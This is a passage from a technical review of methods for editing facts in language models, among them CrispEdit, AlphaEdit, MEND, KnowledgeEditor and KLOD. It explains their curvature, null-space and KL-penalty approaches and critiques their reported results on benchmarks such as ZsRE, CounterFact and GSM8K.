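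The filter enforces the constraint only approximately. It places no limit on movement along the remaining directions, whose curvature is low but usually not zero. The optimiser may also undo some of the filtering, because the published algorithm filters the gradient and the experiments use Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately. If (3, 1) is the only permitted direction for two weights, Adam's first step is in a direction close to (1, 1), which is partly in the forbidden direction. Filtering Adam's step instead of the gradient would avoid this.

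CrispEdit-Seq handles edits that arrive in batches. After training on one batch, it computes $A$ and $S$ for those edits and averages them into the stored factors, so that later training also avoids directions on which the earlier edits depend. It doesn't need to keep the text of old edits. Computing the factors from whole prompts and answers gave 71.1% reliability, whereas computing them from the answers alone gave 12%, even with larger batches. Ikram and colleagues cannot fully explain the difference.

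### Null-space projection

Two older methods, Adam-NSCL and AlphaEdit, use only the inputs to a layer to determine which directions to protect. If the inputs from preserved text have no component along a direction, changing how the layer responds to that direction cannot affect its output on that text. Such directions form the null space of the inputs.

Adam-NSCL applies this to networks that learn a series of tasks, projecting each update onto directions that earlier tasks hardly used. *LibContinual* (2025) explains that the method counts a direction as unused if its singular value is no more than a chosen multiple of the smallest one, and that this restriction limits what the network can still learn. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) compared methods on image classification and found that Adam-NSCL averaged 75.0% accuracy against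 70.8% for EWC, with about the same amount of forgetting.

AlphaEdit adds the projection to a closed-form editor. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of the 100,000 sampled Wikipedia facts. Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ and build a matrix $P$ that projects onto those with eigenvalues close to zero. If those eigenvalues were exactly zero, $PK_0$ would be zero too, and a weight change of the form $\Delta P$ would leave the sampled values intact:

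$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

For one edit with key $k$, where $r = v^* - Wk$ is the missing amount, their solution changes the output at another key $k'$ by

$$\frac{k^\top P k'}{k^\top P k + 1}\; r.$$

This is the interference formula for a linear memory, except that it includes $P$ and a penalty on large updates adds a 1. Overlap between the two keys in protected directions no longer contributes to the interference.

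Protecting some facts from an edit can require a larger weight change, which may disturb facts outside the sample more than an unprotected edit would. Suppose the keys of Gazi University and the Turkish Historical Society have a cosine similarity of 0.6. An edit to the university that must not affect the society can use only the part of the university's key at right angles to the society's, which is 0.8 times as long as the full key. To change the university's answer fully, the weight change must be 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as large as without the protection. With a cosine similarity of 0.95, it must be 3.2 times as large.

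The projection is also only approximate. A sample of 100,000 keys in 14,336 dimensions is unlikely to leave any direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Llama 3 gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9% of the edited prompts and 94.2% of rephrasings. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5 to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and to 51.6 with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores but found that AlphaEdit failed on the smaller models Phi-3 and Gemma 2. They suspect it failed on Gemma 2 because a normalisation step after the MLP rescales the update, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for.

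Ikram and colleagues prove that, for one layer and the same reference data, every direction in the null space of the inputs is also in the null space of $G$. If a weight change $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta W a = 0$ for every reference input $a$, the layer's output stays the same, and so do the logits. $J\Delta$ is therefore zero for every example, and so is $\Delta^\top G \Delta$. The converse is false, because later layers may remove a change in the layer's output before it reaches the logits. In the table of curvatures, protecting the commonly used input rules out every direction in the first column, but CrispEdit with a threshold of 0.9 still allows the direction with curvature 0.5.

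The proof applies to exact null spaces. In practice, both methods use approximate ones with different cut-offs, so CrispEdit may not allow every direction that AlphaEdit allows. An advantage of AlphaEdit's stricter condition is that if $\Delta W a$ is exactly zero, the output for that input stays the same however large the change. A zero in $G$ guarantees this only for small changes.

### 3,000 edits in Llama 3

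Ikram and colleagues tested these methods on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. For CrispEdit, they trained one MLP matrix in each of layers 19 to 23, about 294 million of the model's 8 billion weights, and measured curvature on Wikipedia text. The plain fine-tuning result also appears in their ablation as the run without projection, which suggests that this run trained the same five matrices and was therefore a test of partial fine-tuning.

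The edited models wrote out their answers, and another language model graded them. In the "context" condition, the prompt included an instruction to answer the question and a marker showing where the answer should begin. In the other condition, the model saw only the question. The table gives results for 3,000 ZsRE edits. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Method | Reliability, context | Generalisation, context | Reliability, no context | Generalisation, no context | IFEval | GSM8K |
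|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 43.1 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 15.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 60.6 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.0 | 57.4 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 62.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 | 70.2 | 74.0 |

The capability scores come from 200 questions per benchmark, which gives GSM8K a standard error of about 3 points. CrispEdit's rise from 73.5 to 76.0 is therefore not evidence of better arithmetic, but the fall to 50.0 under plain fine-tuning is too large to be chance. Preserving the model's other abilities probably improved the edit scores too. In sample outputs, the fine-tuned model learned that a bird was an "endangered species" but then repeated the phrase without stopping. Such repetition counts as wrong under the grading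 instructions.

Methods without a projection can also preserve these abilities. Yang and colleagues' single-layer method kept GSM8K at 75.5, though its reliability with context was lower, at 69.5%. Adam-NSCL did worse than plain fine-tuning on edits, IFEval and GSM8K, whereas the subset proof would suggest that it learns too little but preserves a lot. Its approximate null space was probably too loose to protect much.

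CrispEdit did worse than AlphaEdit on bare questions from the other datasets. On WikiBigEdit, a third collection of edits, its reliability without context was 28.4%, against 73.9% for AlphaEdit. On CounterFact it was 38.4% against 50.5%. But AlphaEdit's GSM8K scores fell to 58.0 and 37.5 after these edits, while CrispEdit's stayed at 74.0 or higher.

CrispEdit also protected facts close to the edits much less well than it protected general abilities. After the CounterFact edits, the score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.4 to 55.2 with CrispEdit, to 47.9 with plain fine-tuning and to 69.1 with AlphaEdit. On ZsRE, where the locality questions are more distant from the edits, the score fell from 37.8 to 32.3 with CrispEdit and to 22.9 with plain fine-tuning.

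The results were also weaker on a smaller model. In the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, CrispEdit reached 77.8% reliability on ZsRE with context and left the GSM8K score unchanged, but the IFEval score fell from 48.3 to 32.8. Raising the number of edits in Llama 3 did less harm. After 10,000 ZsRE edits, reliability with context was 77.4% and the GSM8K score was 71.0, although reliability without context fell to 31.1%.

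### How much text and how strict a threshold

CrispEdit needs little reference text. Ikram and colleagues repeated the ZsRE test with different numbers of Wikipedia samples, keeping the threshold at 0.9.

| Reference samples | Reliability, context | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 57.5 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 78.4 | 75.0 |
| 10,000 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 72.0 |

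A hundred samples were enough to preserve arithmetic. So few samples can contain only a tiny fraction of the facts the model knows, so the projection probably protects mostly directions the model uses for nearly all text. This would also explain why it preserved general abilities better than facts closely related to the edited ones. Beyond 500 samples, adding more did not clearly improve preservation, and reliability declined.

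The threshold had a larger effect. These runs used 10,000 samples.

| Threshold $\gamma$ | ZsRE reliability, context | GSM8K after ZsRE edits | CounterFact reliability, context | GSM8K after CounterFact edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| 0.7 | 80.5 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 72.5 |
| 0.9 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| 0.99 | 37.8 | 73.0 | 51.6 | 76.5 |

Ikram and colleagues describe preservation as reasonably robust even at a threshold of 0.5, which is true for ZsRE but not for CounterFact, where the model lost 30 points on GSM8K. At 0.99, the filter removed so many directions that the model learned far fewer edits.

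The main results use a threshold of 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for the other two datasets, which are the best or nearly the best values in these same tests. The competing methods used settings their developers chose earlier. With a threshold of 0.9 on ZsRE, CrispEdit's reliability is about the same as AlphaEdit's, and its remaining advantage is that it preserves the model's abilities.

### GEDIT's core directions

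*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents GEDIT, a closed-form editor like AlphaEdit that involves no fine-tuning. GEDIT finds the directions that account for most of the variation (for example, 85%) in a layer's keys on Wikipedia text, and blocks any change along them. It penalises changes along the other directions, with a strength chosen separately for each edit.

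The strength depends on what they call editability, $\mathcal{E}$, which is high when the edited key lies in directions that other knowledge rarely uses. They prove that a single edit achieves a fraction $\mathcal{E}/(1+\mathcal{E})$ of the intended change. GEDIT adjusts the penalty until $\mathcal{E}$ reaches a chosen value. For example, a value of 2 gives every edit two-thirds of its intended change. With a fixed penalty, edits with low editability tended to fail, while those with high editability succeeded more often but disturbed neighbouring facts more.

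In one test, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, one at a time. AlphaEdit's scores fell to zero on both the edits and other facts. Adding GEDIT's protected core to AlphaEdit raised its success on the edits to 77.8%. Liu and colleagues' formula covers single edits and doesn't account for conflicts between edits made together.

### Large movements and missing facts

Curvature describes only the effect of small changes, so it can badly underestimate the risk to facts that the model predicts with high confidence. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the correct one a probability of 0.999, a log-odds lead of 6.9. The curvature with respect to that lead is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001, because a small shift hardly changes such a confident prediction. If an edit reduces the lead by 8, the quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.03. The actual KL divergence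 is about 1.4, and the wrong answer is now more probable than the correct one. This may be one reason why Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that supposedly unimportant directions mattered.

Measuring the curvature again during training would help. Ikram and colleagues did this in a small experiment. They trained a network to classify pictures of clothing after it had learned handwritten digits, and recomputed the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. For the same performance on clothing, projections based on the Hessian or the Gauss–Newton matrix preserved performance on digits better than Adam-NSCL's projection did. For Llama 3, CrispEdit used the curvature at the original weights throughout.

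A direction can also look safe to change just because nothing in the sampled reference text depends on it. Suresh and Hariharan point out that AlphaEdit computes its null space once, from a fixed sample. In their tests on Llama 3, the MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over 10,000 edits. A developer could add the neighbours of each edit to the sample, but the closer their keys are to the edited key, the larger the weight change the edit requires.

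## Penalising changes in the model's outputs

Curvature estimates in advance how much a weight change will alter the model's outputs. Another approach is to run the model on some protected inputs during training and measure the change directly. Let $\theta_0$ be the pre-edit weights and $S$ a set of inputs whose answers should stay the same. For an edit with prompt $x$ and new answer $y^*$, the loss becomes

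$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) + \lambda \; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x' \in S} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big).$$

The first term trains the model to give the new answer. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is an output penalty that grows as the model's probabilities on the protected inputs move away from their original values.

For a single next token, the KL divergence is $\sum_v p_{\theta_0}(v)\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Each token's log ratio is weighted by its original probability, so the penalty is large when the edited model assigns a very low probability to a token that was likely under the original model.

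De Cao and colleagues prefer this penalty to a cap on weight movement because a tiny change in the weights can completely change the output for many inputs. The penalty also stays accurate when the weights move far, unlike the quadratic formula, because training recomputes it as the weights change.

However, the penalty has no effect on the first training step, because its gradient with respect to the logits at $x'$ is $p_\theta - p_{\theta_0}$, which is zero while the two models are identical. The penalty can only counteract changes in the outputs after they have occurred.

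### Which inputs to protect

The simplest choice is to penalise changes on random inputs similar to those the model normally receives. Mitchell and colleagues use unrelated questions for question-answering models and passages of web text for GPT-J. *ACE* (2025) uses short neutral prompts about the edited subject, of the form "[subject] is a", while searching for the internal vector that produces the new answer. A third option is to apply the penalty to the edit prompt, which requires no other text.

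Each protected input adds computation, because training needs the probabilities from both the edited model and the original. The original's probabilities can come from a second copy of the model or from stored results. Longer answers are a bigger problem because there are far too many to sum over. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly $3 \times 10^{25}$ five-token answers. Mitchell and colleagues instead feed both models a reference answer and compare their next-token probabilities at each of its tokens. De Cao and colleagues restrict the sum to the most probable answers that a search finds.

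The penalty is zero for any weight change that leaves the outputs on $S$ intact, even if outputs for other inputs change. Even within $S$, the average can be small despite a serious error. If the edit changes the answer to one input in a thousand, with a KL divergence of 1.4, and the other outputs stay the same, the average is only 0.0014.

Mitchell and colleagues train MEND with a penalty on changes to the model's answers to randomly chosen questions, but they show that an edit can still make related answers wrong. They edited a T5 model with 770 million weights to answer "Opel" when asked which company makes the Astra. The edited model still gave Ford for the Mustang and Jeep for the Wrangler, but it now gave Opel for the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, which it had answered correctly before. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that random questions are too easy to prevent such errors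 and suggest choosing harder ones. For this edit, other questions about car makers would be an obvious choice.

### Fine-tuning with the penalty added

Mitchell and colleagues also added the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. They trained only the MLPs in the last three blocks of each GPT-style model, for at most 100 steps per edit. For each edit, they trained the model on a new ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and they applied the penalty to one new passage at each step. Edit success is the average accuracy on the edited passage and shortened versions of it.

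| Model | Edit success, no penalty | Edit success, penalty | Rise in perplexity, no penalty | Rise in perplexity, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2, 82 million weights | 29% | 17% | 0.938 | 0.059 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 55% | 40% | 0.195 | 0.026 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 80% | 36% | 0.125 | 0.109 |

The penalty removed most of the damage in the two smaller models, but fewer edits succeeded. In GPT-J, it removed little of the damage and more than halved edit success. Mitchell and colleagues multiplied the edit loss by 0.01, and by 0.001 for GPT-J, because the penalty had little effect at larger values. This low weight may partly explain the failed edits, since 100 steps may have been too few to learn them.

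### Editable Training

The next three methods use the penalty before any edit is needed. They train on many sample edits to learn how to make new ones without changing other outputs.

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, train the model itself so that later gradient steps do less harm. At each training step, their method, Editable Training, makes a trial edit by gradient descent. If $\theta$ are the current weights and $\theta'$ the weights after the trial edit, it then minimises

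$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}}\,\max\big(0,\, \ell_e(\theta')\big) + c_{\text{loc}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the loss on the model's normal task. The second uses $\ell_e$, the log-probability of the top answer minus that of the wanted answer, and falls to zero once the wanted answer is the most probable one. The third is the output penalty. The method differentiates through the trial edit's gradient steps, so it can adjust $\theta$ to make the next edit cleaner without a helper network.

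Most of the experiments used image classifiers. Sinitsin and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, to sort pictures into ten classes, then assigned random labels to 1,000 test images, one at a time. They measured drawdown, the average change in test error caused by one edit. When gradient descent could change the whole network, Editable Training cut drawdown from 3.8 to 1.42 percentage points, and the error before editing hardly changed (from 6.3% to 6.34%).

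These experiments also compared global and partial training. Without Editable Training, training the whole network with gradient descent did less damage than training any one of its four groups of layers (drawdown of 4.76 to 18.3 points). With RMSProp, an optimiser related to Adam, training only the best group did slightly less damage than training the whole network (1.77 points against 2.29). After Editable Training, gradient descent did about the same damage whether it changed the whole network or only that group. This agrees with the interference kernel's prediction for partial training.

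Preparing an already trained network for editing was harder. On the much larger ImageNet collection, further training with this method reduced drawdown only from 3.89 to 3.78 points when edits changed ResNet-18's existing layers. When edits changed a newly added layer instead, the method reduced drawdown to 0.57 points, compared with 2.80 when the same layer was trained without the editing terms.

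Editable Training reduced the translation quality lost per edit from 0.76 to 0.17 BLEU points in a German-to-English transformer that scored about 34.8 BLEU. The edits changed only the last decoder layer.

The main obstacle to using the method on language models is memory. It has to store the whole model's activations and gradients throughout the trial edit, and applying it to an already trained model also requires an unmodified copy as a reference. Mitchell and colleagues could not run it on models with billions of weights. On the 82-million-weight distilGPT-2, it outperformed MEND, with 93% edit success and a perplexity rise of 0.094, compared with 86% and 0.225 for MEND.

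### KnowledgeEditor

KnowledgeEditor leaves the model alone until an edit is needed and trains a separate network to calculate the weight change. De Cao and colleagues object that Editable Training only penalises damage, so a large enough gain on the edit can still outweigh it. They set a limit instead. For an edit from the old answer $y$ to the new answer $a$, the helper network $g$, with its own weights $\phi$, solves

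$$\min_\phi \sum_{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{P}^x} \mathcal{L}(\theta';\, \hat{x}, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{O}^x} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x')\big) \le m,$$

where $\theta' = \theta + g(x, y, a; \phi)$. The set $\mathcal{P}^x$ contains the edited question and any rephrasings available for training, $\mathcal{O}^x$ contains other questions, and $m$ is the largest total change allowed. Choosing $m$ in advance is difficult, so training starts with a loose limit and multiplies it by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of the edits succeed.

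In practice, the constraint differs less from a penalty than it appears to. De Cao and colleagues cannot solve the constrained problem exactly, so they add the constraint to the loss with a multiplier and estimate the constraint from a sample of questions. They also apply it only while training the helper network, and the method does not check the KL divergence when someone later makes a real edit.

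The helper network receives the question, the old answer, the new answer and the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. For each weight matrix, it returns four vectors and one number. Multiplying the vectors in pairs gives two matrices, one that scales every entry of the gradient and one that is added to the result. The number sets the overall size of the change. Returning vectors keeps the output small, since outputting a separate value for every weight would require an enormous network.

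De Cao and colleagues tested single edits on BART-base, a 139-million-weight model trained to answer ZsRE questions. Their table is useful because it includes fine-tuning all the layers.

| Method | New answer given | Unrelated answers kept | New answer on human rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.7% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0% | 67.6% | 98.8% |
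| Fine-tuning with a cap, first layer | 81.4% | 92.9% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap, all layers | 80.7% | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Helper network trained with a limit on weight distance | 99.1% | 46.7% | 99.2% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.7% | 98.7% | 92.1% |
| KnowledgeEditor with rephrasings and repeated updates | 99.6% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

Global fine-tuning changed about a third of the unrelated answers after a single edit, even though training stopped as soon as the model gave the new answer. KnowledgeEditor changed fewer than 2%.

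The fifth method's low score does not prove that limits on weight distance don't work, although De Cao and colleagues treat it as proof. Capped fine-tuning of all layers also limits weight movement, and it kept 95.6% of the unrelated answers, though it learned fewer edits. The edits were also fairly easy, because the new answers came from the model's own list of probable alternatives, unlike those in CounterFact.

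The method rarely worked on larger models. When Mitchell and colleagues tried it on four models with 2.7 to 11 billion weights, edit success was between 0% and 4%.

### MEND

MEND also trains helper networks, but they start from a more detailed description of the gradient. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the input to the matrix and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, but these two vectors have only 20,000 between them. MEND's network receives $u$ and $\delta$ and returns altered versions, $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$. The edit is then

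$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha \sum_i \tilde{\delta}_i \tilde{u}_i^\top,$$

with one term for each token and a learned step size $\alpha$. At first, the network returns its inputs unchanged, so MEND begins as an ordinary gradient step and learns how to improve on it.

The linear memory shows how such an alteration can help. Each term changes the output at another key $k'$ by $-\alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,(\tilde{u}^\top k')$. A network can therefore reduce interference by learning to make $\tilde{u}$ overlap less with the keys of unrelated inputs while keeping its overlap with the key of the edited question.

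MEND's training loss is

$$0.1 \times \big(-\log p_{\tilde{\theta}}(y'_e \mid x'_e)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde{\theta}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}$ are the edited weights, $x'_e$ is a rephrasing of the edited question with answer $y'_e$, and $x_{\text{loc}}$ is a randomly chosen input. The network computes the edit from the original wording, but the loss measures its effect on the rephrasing, so training directly rewards generalisation.

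In the Wikipedia experiment with GPT-J, MEND reached 88% edit success and raised perplexity by 0.031, compared with 80% and 0.125 for plain fine-tuning of the same MLPs. MEND makes several edits at once by adding up their separate weight changes. On BART-base, edit success fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125, although accuracy on other questions fell by only about one percentage point.

### Later tests of MEND

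A helper network trained on one kind of edit may do worse on others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, trained MEND on UniEdit, a large collection of facts from 25 subject areas, and tested it on several collections. On UniEdit, MEND's locality was above 95% in all four models. The next table gives the CounterFact results for two of those models. The fine-tuning baseline uses settings from earlier work, where such baselines usually train only one or a few layers.

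| Model and method, CounterFact | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.9 | 62.9 | 92.2 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 97.5 | 41.9 | 84.2 |
| GPT-J, MEND with extra training data | 96.6 | 73.5 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion weights), fine-tuning | 100.0 | 86.3 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3, MEND | 97.7 | 44.8 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3, MEND with extra training data | 96.5 | 70.5 | 91.4 |

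MEND protected other facts far better than fine-tuning in the small Qwen3, but worse in GPT-J and in the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, where its locality was 83.5 against 88.9 for fine-tuning. A little extra training data raised both its generalisation and its locality, so the choice of practice edits mattered a great deal.

Long series of edits are also difficult because the helper network was trained on gradients at the original weights, and each edit moves the model further from them. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work showing that such methods tend to become unstable beyond about 1,000 facts. Their own helper network produces LoRA matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, but they use it to add a large body of knowledge, not to study editing.

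### How cross-entropy changes the other answers

KLOD returns to ordinary fine-tuning without a helper network. Jeong and colleagues begin by noting that cross-entropy at the edited prompt lowers the logits of the other answers as a side effect. Suppose the edit moves Gazi University to Glasgow and the model has only four possible answers. If one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 acted directly on the logits, it would raise Glasgow's logit by 1 minus its probability and lower each other answer's logit by that answer's probability.

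| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow (target) | 0.02 | +0.98 | 0.08 |
| Ankara | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.54 |
| Istanbul | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.26 |
| Izmir | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

The step reduces the ratio of Ankara's probability to Istanbul's from 3.5 to 2.1. The edit only needs to make Glasgow more likely, but cross-entropy also changes this ratio because it lowers the most probable alternative the most.

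Lowering the probability of "Ankara" as the location of Gazi University also lowers it for the Turkish Historical Society, because the model uses shared weights for both facts. CounterFact's neighbouring facts are especially exposed to this effect because they all have the same answer as the edited fact had before the edit.

### KLOD's three terms

The first term replaces cross-entropy with a one-sided loss on the log-odds $o_t$ of the correct token at each position $t$ of the answer:

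$$L_{\text{odds}} = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \max\Big(0,\; \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - o_t\Big).$$

With the threshold $\alpha$ set to 0.85, the loss for a token is zero once its log-odds reach 1.73. Like OVERTONE, this loss stops training on each token of an answer separately. Below the threshold, the gradient with respect to the target's logit stays at −1 instead of shrinking as it does under cross-entropy. But the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction, so this loss still lowers Ankara's logit more than Istanbul's.

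The second term corrects that. It removes the target from the list of answers, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and penalises the KL divergence between the original and edited versions:

$$q_\theta(v) = \frac{p_\theta(v)}{1 - p_\theta(\text{target})}, \qquad L_{\text{nt}} = \text{average over } t \text{ of } D_{\text{KL}}(q_{\theta_0} \,\|\, q_\theta).$$

In the example, the rescaled probabilities of Ankara, Istanbul and Izmir are 0.71, 0.20 and 0.08 before the step, and 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13 after it. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.03.

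Removing the target prevents the penalty from opposing the edit. Suppose training raises the probability of Glasgow to 0.85 and lowers those of the other three answers by the same factor. A KL penalty on all four answers would be 1.76, even though the edit changed only what it had to. With the target removed, the penalty is zero because the other three answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

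The third term applies to the prompt. While reading "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the model also predicts each next word of the prompt. None of these predictions needs to change, so $L_{\text{prefix}}$ penalises the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at those positions. The prediction made after the last word of the prompt belongs to the answer, so the first two terms cover it. The full loss is

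$$L_{\text{KLOD}} = L_{\text{odds}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{nt}} + 1.2\,L_{\text{prefix}}.$$

All three terms use only the edit's prompt and answer, so KLOD needs no sample of unrelated text. However, it can protect other questions only through their similarity to the edited ones.

### Results after 3,000 edits

Jeong and colleagues compared KLOD with LocFT-BF, Yang and colleagues' method of training one matrix with repeated passes over all the edits. Both methods trained the same MLP matrix, in layer 22 of Llama3-8B-Instruct or layer 6 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used the same schedule. The edit scores are the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct earlier tokens.

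| Model and test set | Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |
| | KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |
| Llama 3, ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.93 | 89.21 | 51.24 | 62.10 |
| | KLOD | 99.89 | 86.85 | 86.47 | 61.42 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 99.63 | 55.20 | 8.13 | 50.05 |
| | KLOD | 99.60 | 68.10 | 29.45 | 50.48 |
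| Qwen2.5, ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.92 | 88.56 | 68.72 | 57.27 |
| | KLOD | 99.92 | 87.92 | 78.50 | 56.80 |

KLOD improved locality in all four comparisons and hardly affected reliability. In Llama 3, it also kept capability close to the unedited model's 62.11 after the CounterFact edits, while LocFT-BF lost about 20 points. The locality gain on CounterFact is unlikely to be luck, since locality averaged 46.5 over three training runs with different random seeds, compared with 1.9 for LocFT-BF.

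The main drawback was weaker generalisation, which fell by about eight points on CounterFact in Llama 3. The gap was similar when the models wrote their own answers to 500 of the edits, with 48.0% of rephrasings correct for KLOD and 53.0% for LocFT-BF. KLOD protects other facts partly by editing more weakly, since lowering the threshold improves locality and worsens generalisation. But weaker editing doesn't seem to explain all of the protection, because with $\alpha$ set to 1, KLOD beat LocFT-BF on both measures, reaching 62.35 on generalisation and 19.48 on locality. In Qwen2.5, it beat LocFT-BF on both at the standard threshold.

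Even with KLOD, locality on CounterFact is poor. More than half of the tested predictions about neighbouring facts changed in Llama 3, and about 70% in Qwen2.5. Jeong and colleagues describe KLOD as reducing the damage rather than eliminating it. KLOD's advantage in locality lasted over many more edits. After 150,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, locality was around 60 with KLOD and around 30 with LocFT-BF, while the two methods had similar reliability.

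KLOD requires modest additional computation. On CounterFact, it took 0.37 seconds per edit in Llama 3, compared with 0.16 seconds for LocFT-BF, mostly because it also computes the original model's probabilities.

### Measuring the change in outputs

Jeong and colleagues also measured KL divergences between the original and edited Llama 3 after the CounterFact edits.

| Where the outputs differ | LocFT-BF | KLOD |
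|---|---|---|
| Edit prompts, predictions within the prompt | 2.697 | 0.031 |
| Edit prompts, answers with the target removed | 8.967 | 0.147 |
| Unrelated prompts, predictions within the prompt | 2.481 | 0.135 |
| Unrelated prompts, answers | 10.135 | 1.126 |

The first two rows mostly confirm that training worked, because KLOD's loss penalises those two quantities directly. The last two are better evidence, since neither method trained on the unrelated prompts. A KL divergence of 10.1 means that tokens that were likely under the original model became about 25,000 times less probable, on a geometric average weighted by their original probabilities. With KLOD, they became about three times less probable.

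The edits usually damaged predictions about neighbouring facts without switching them to the new answer. With the one-sided loss alone, nearly 98% of these predictions changed, but only 19% switched to a token from the corresponding edit's new answer. KLOD reduced these figures to 55% and 12%. Some of the other changes may be switches to answers from the remaining 2,999 edits, because the analysis compares each neighbouring fact only with its own edit.

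### What each term contributes

Removing parts of the loss shows that the penalties account for most of the gain. The table gives results for Llama 3.

| Loss | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact locality | CounterFact capability | ZsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 | 86.47 |
| Without the prompt penalty | 52.05 | 41.30 | 60.70 | 81.26 |
| Without the penalty on non-target answers | 52.70 | 9.15 | 60.78 | 82.09 |
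| Without either penalty | 61.73 | 2.02 | 44.24 | 50.93 |
| Cross-entropy alone | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 | 51.24 |

Either penalty was enough to preserve capability. On CounterFact, preserving neighbouring facts depended mainly on the penalty on non-target answers, while on ZsRE the two penalties mattered about equally. This could be because CounterFact's neighbouring facts share the edited fact's old answer, and the penalty on non-target answers stops training from pushing that answer down more than the others. ZsRE's locality questions rarely share an answer with the edits.

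On CounterFact, the penalty on non-target answers also helped more when the new answer was initially less likely. Jeong and colleagues divided the edits into four groups by the new answer's original probability. Adding this penalty to the one-sided loss raised locality by 45.7 points in the lowest-probability group and by 33.3 points in the highest. They found no such pattern on ZsRE.

Excluding the target answer from the penalty improved locality. With no prompt penalty, replacing the penalty on non-target answers with a KL penalty over all answers lowered CounterFact locality from 41.30 to 32.90. The one-sided loss helped little alone but more when combined with the penalty on non-target answers. Replacing the one-sided loss with cross-entropy in that combination, also with no prompt penalty, lowered locality from 41.30 to 26.77.

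In a closer comparison, Jeong and colleagues used cross-entropy that stopped once the average loss over the answer passed a threshold. They adjusted its penalties until it generalised about as well as KLOD, and its locality was then 37.50, against 44.75 for KLOD. Most of the improvement over plain cross-entropy therefore does not require the new one-sided loss.

Every KLOD run trained a single matrix, so the method is untested under global fine-tuning. The loss doesn't depend on which weights can change, so a developer could apply it to all of them. But the penalties cover only the edit prompts, and when every weight is free, there are many more ways for training to change other outputs while keeping those stable. The closest evidence is from KnowledgeEditor, which could change weight matrices throughout BART-base and still kept 98.7% of unrelated answers. However, that experiment used single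 edits and a far smaller model, and its training, unlike KLOD's, penalised changes on a sample of other questions.

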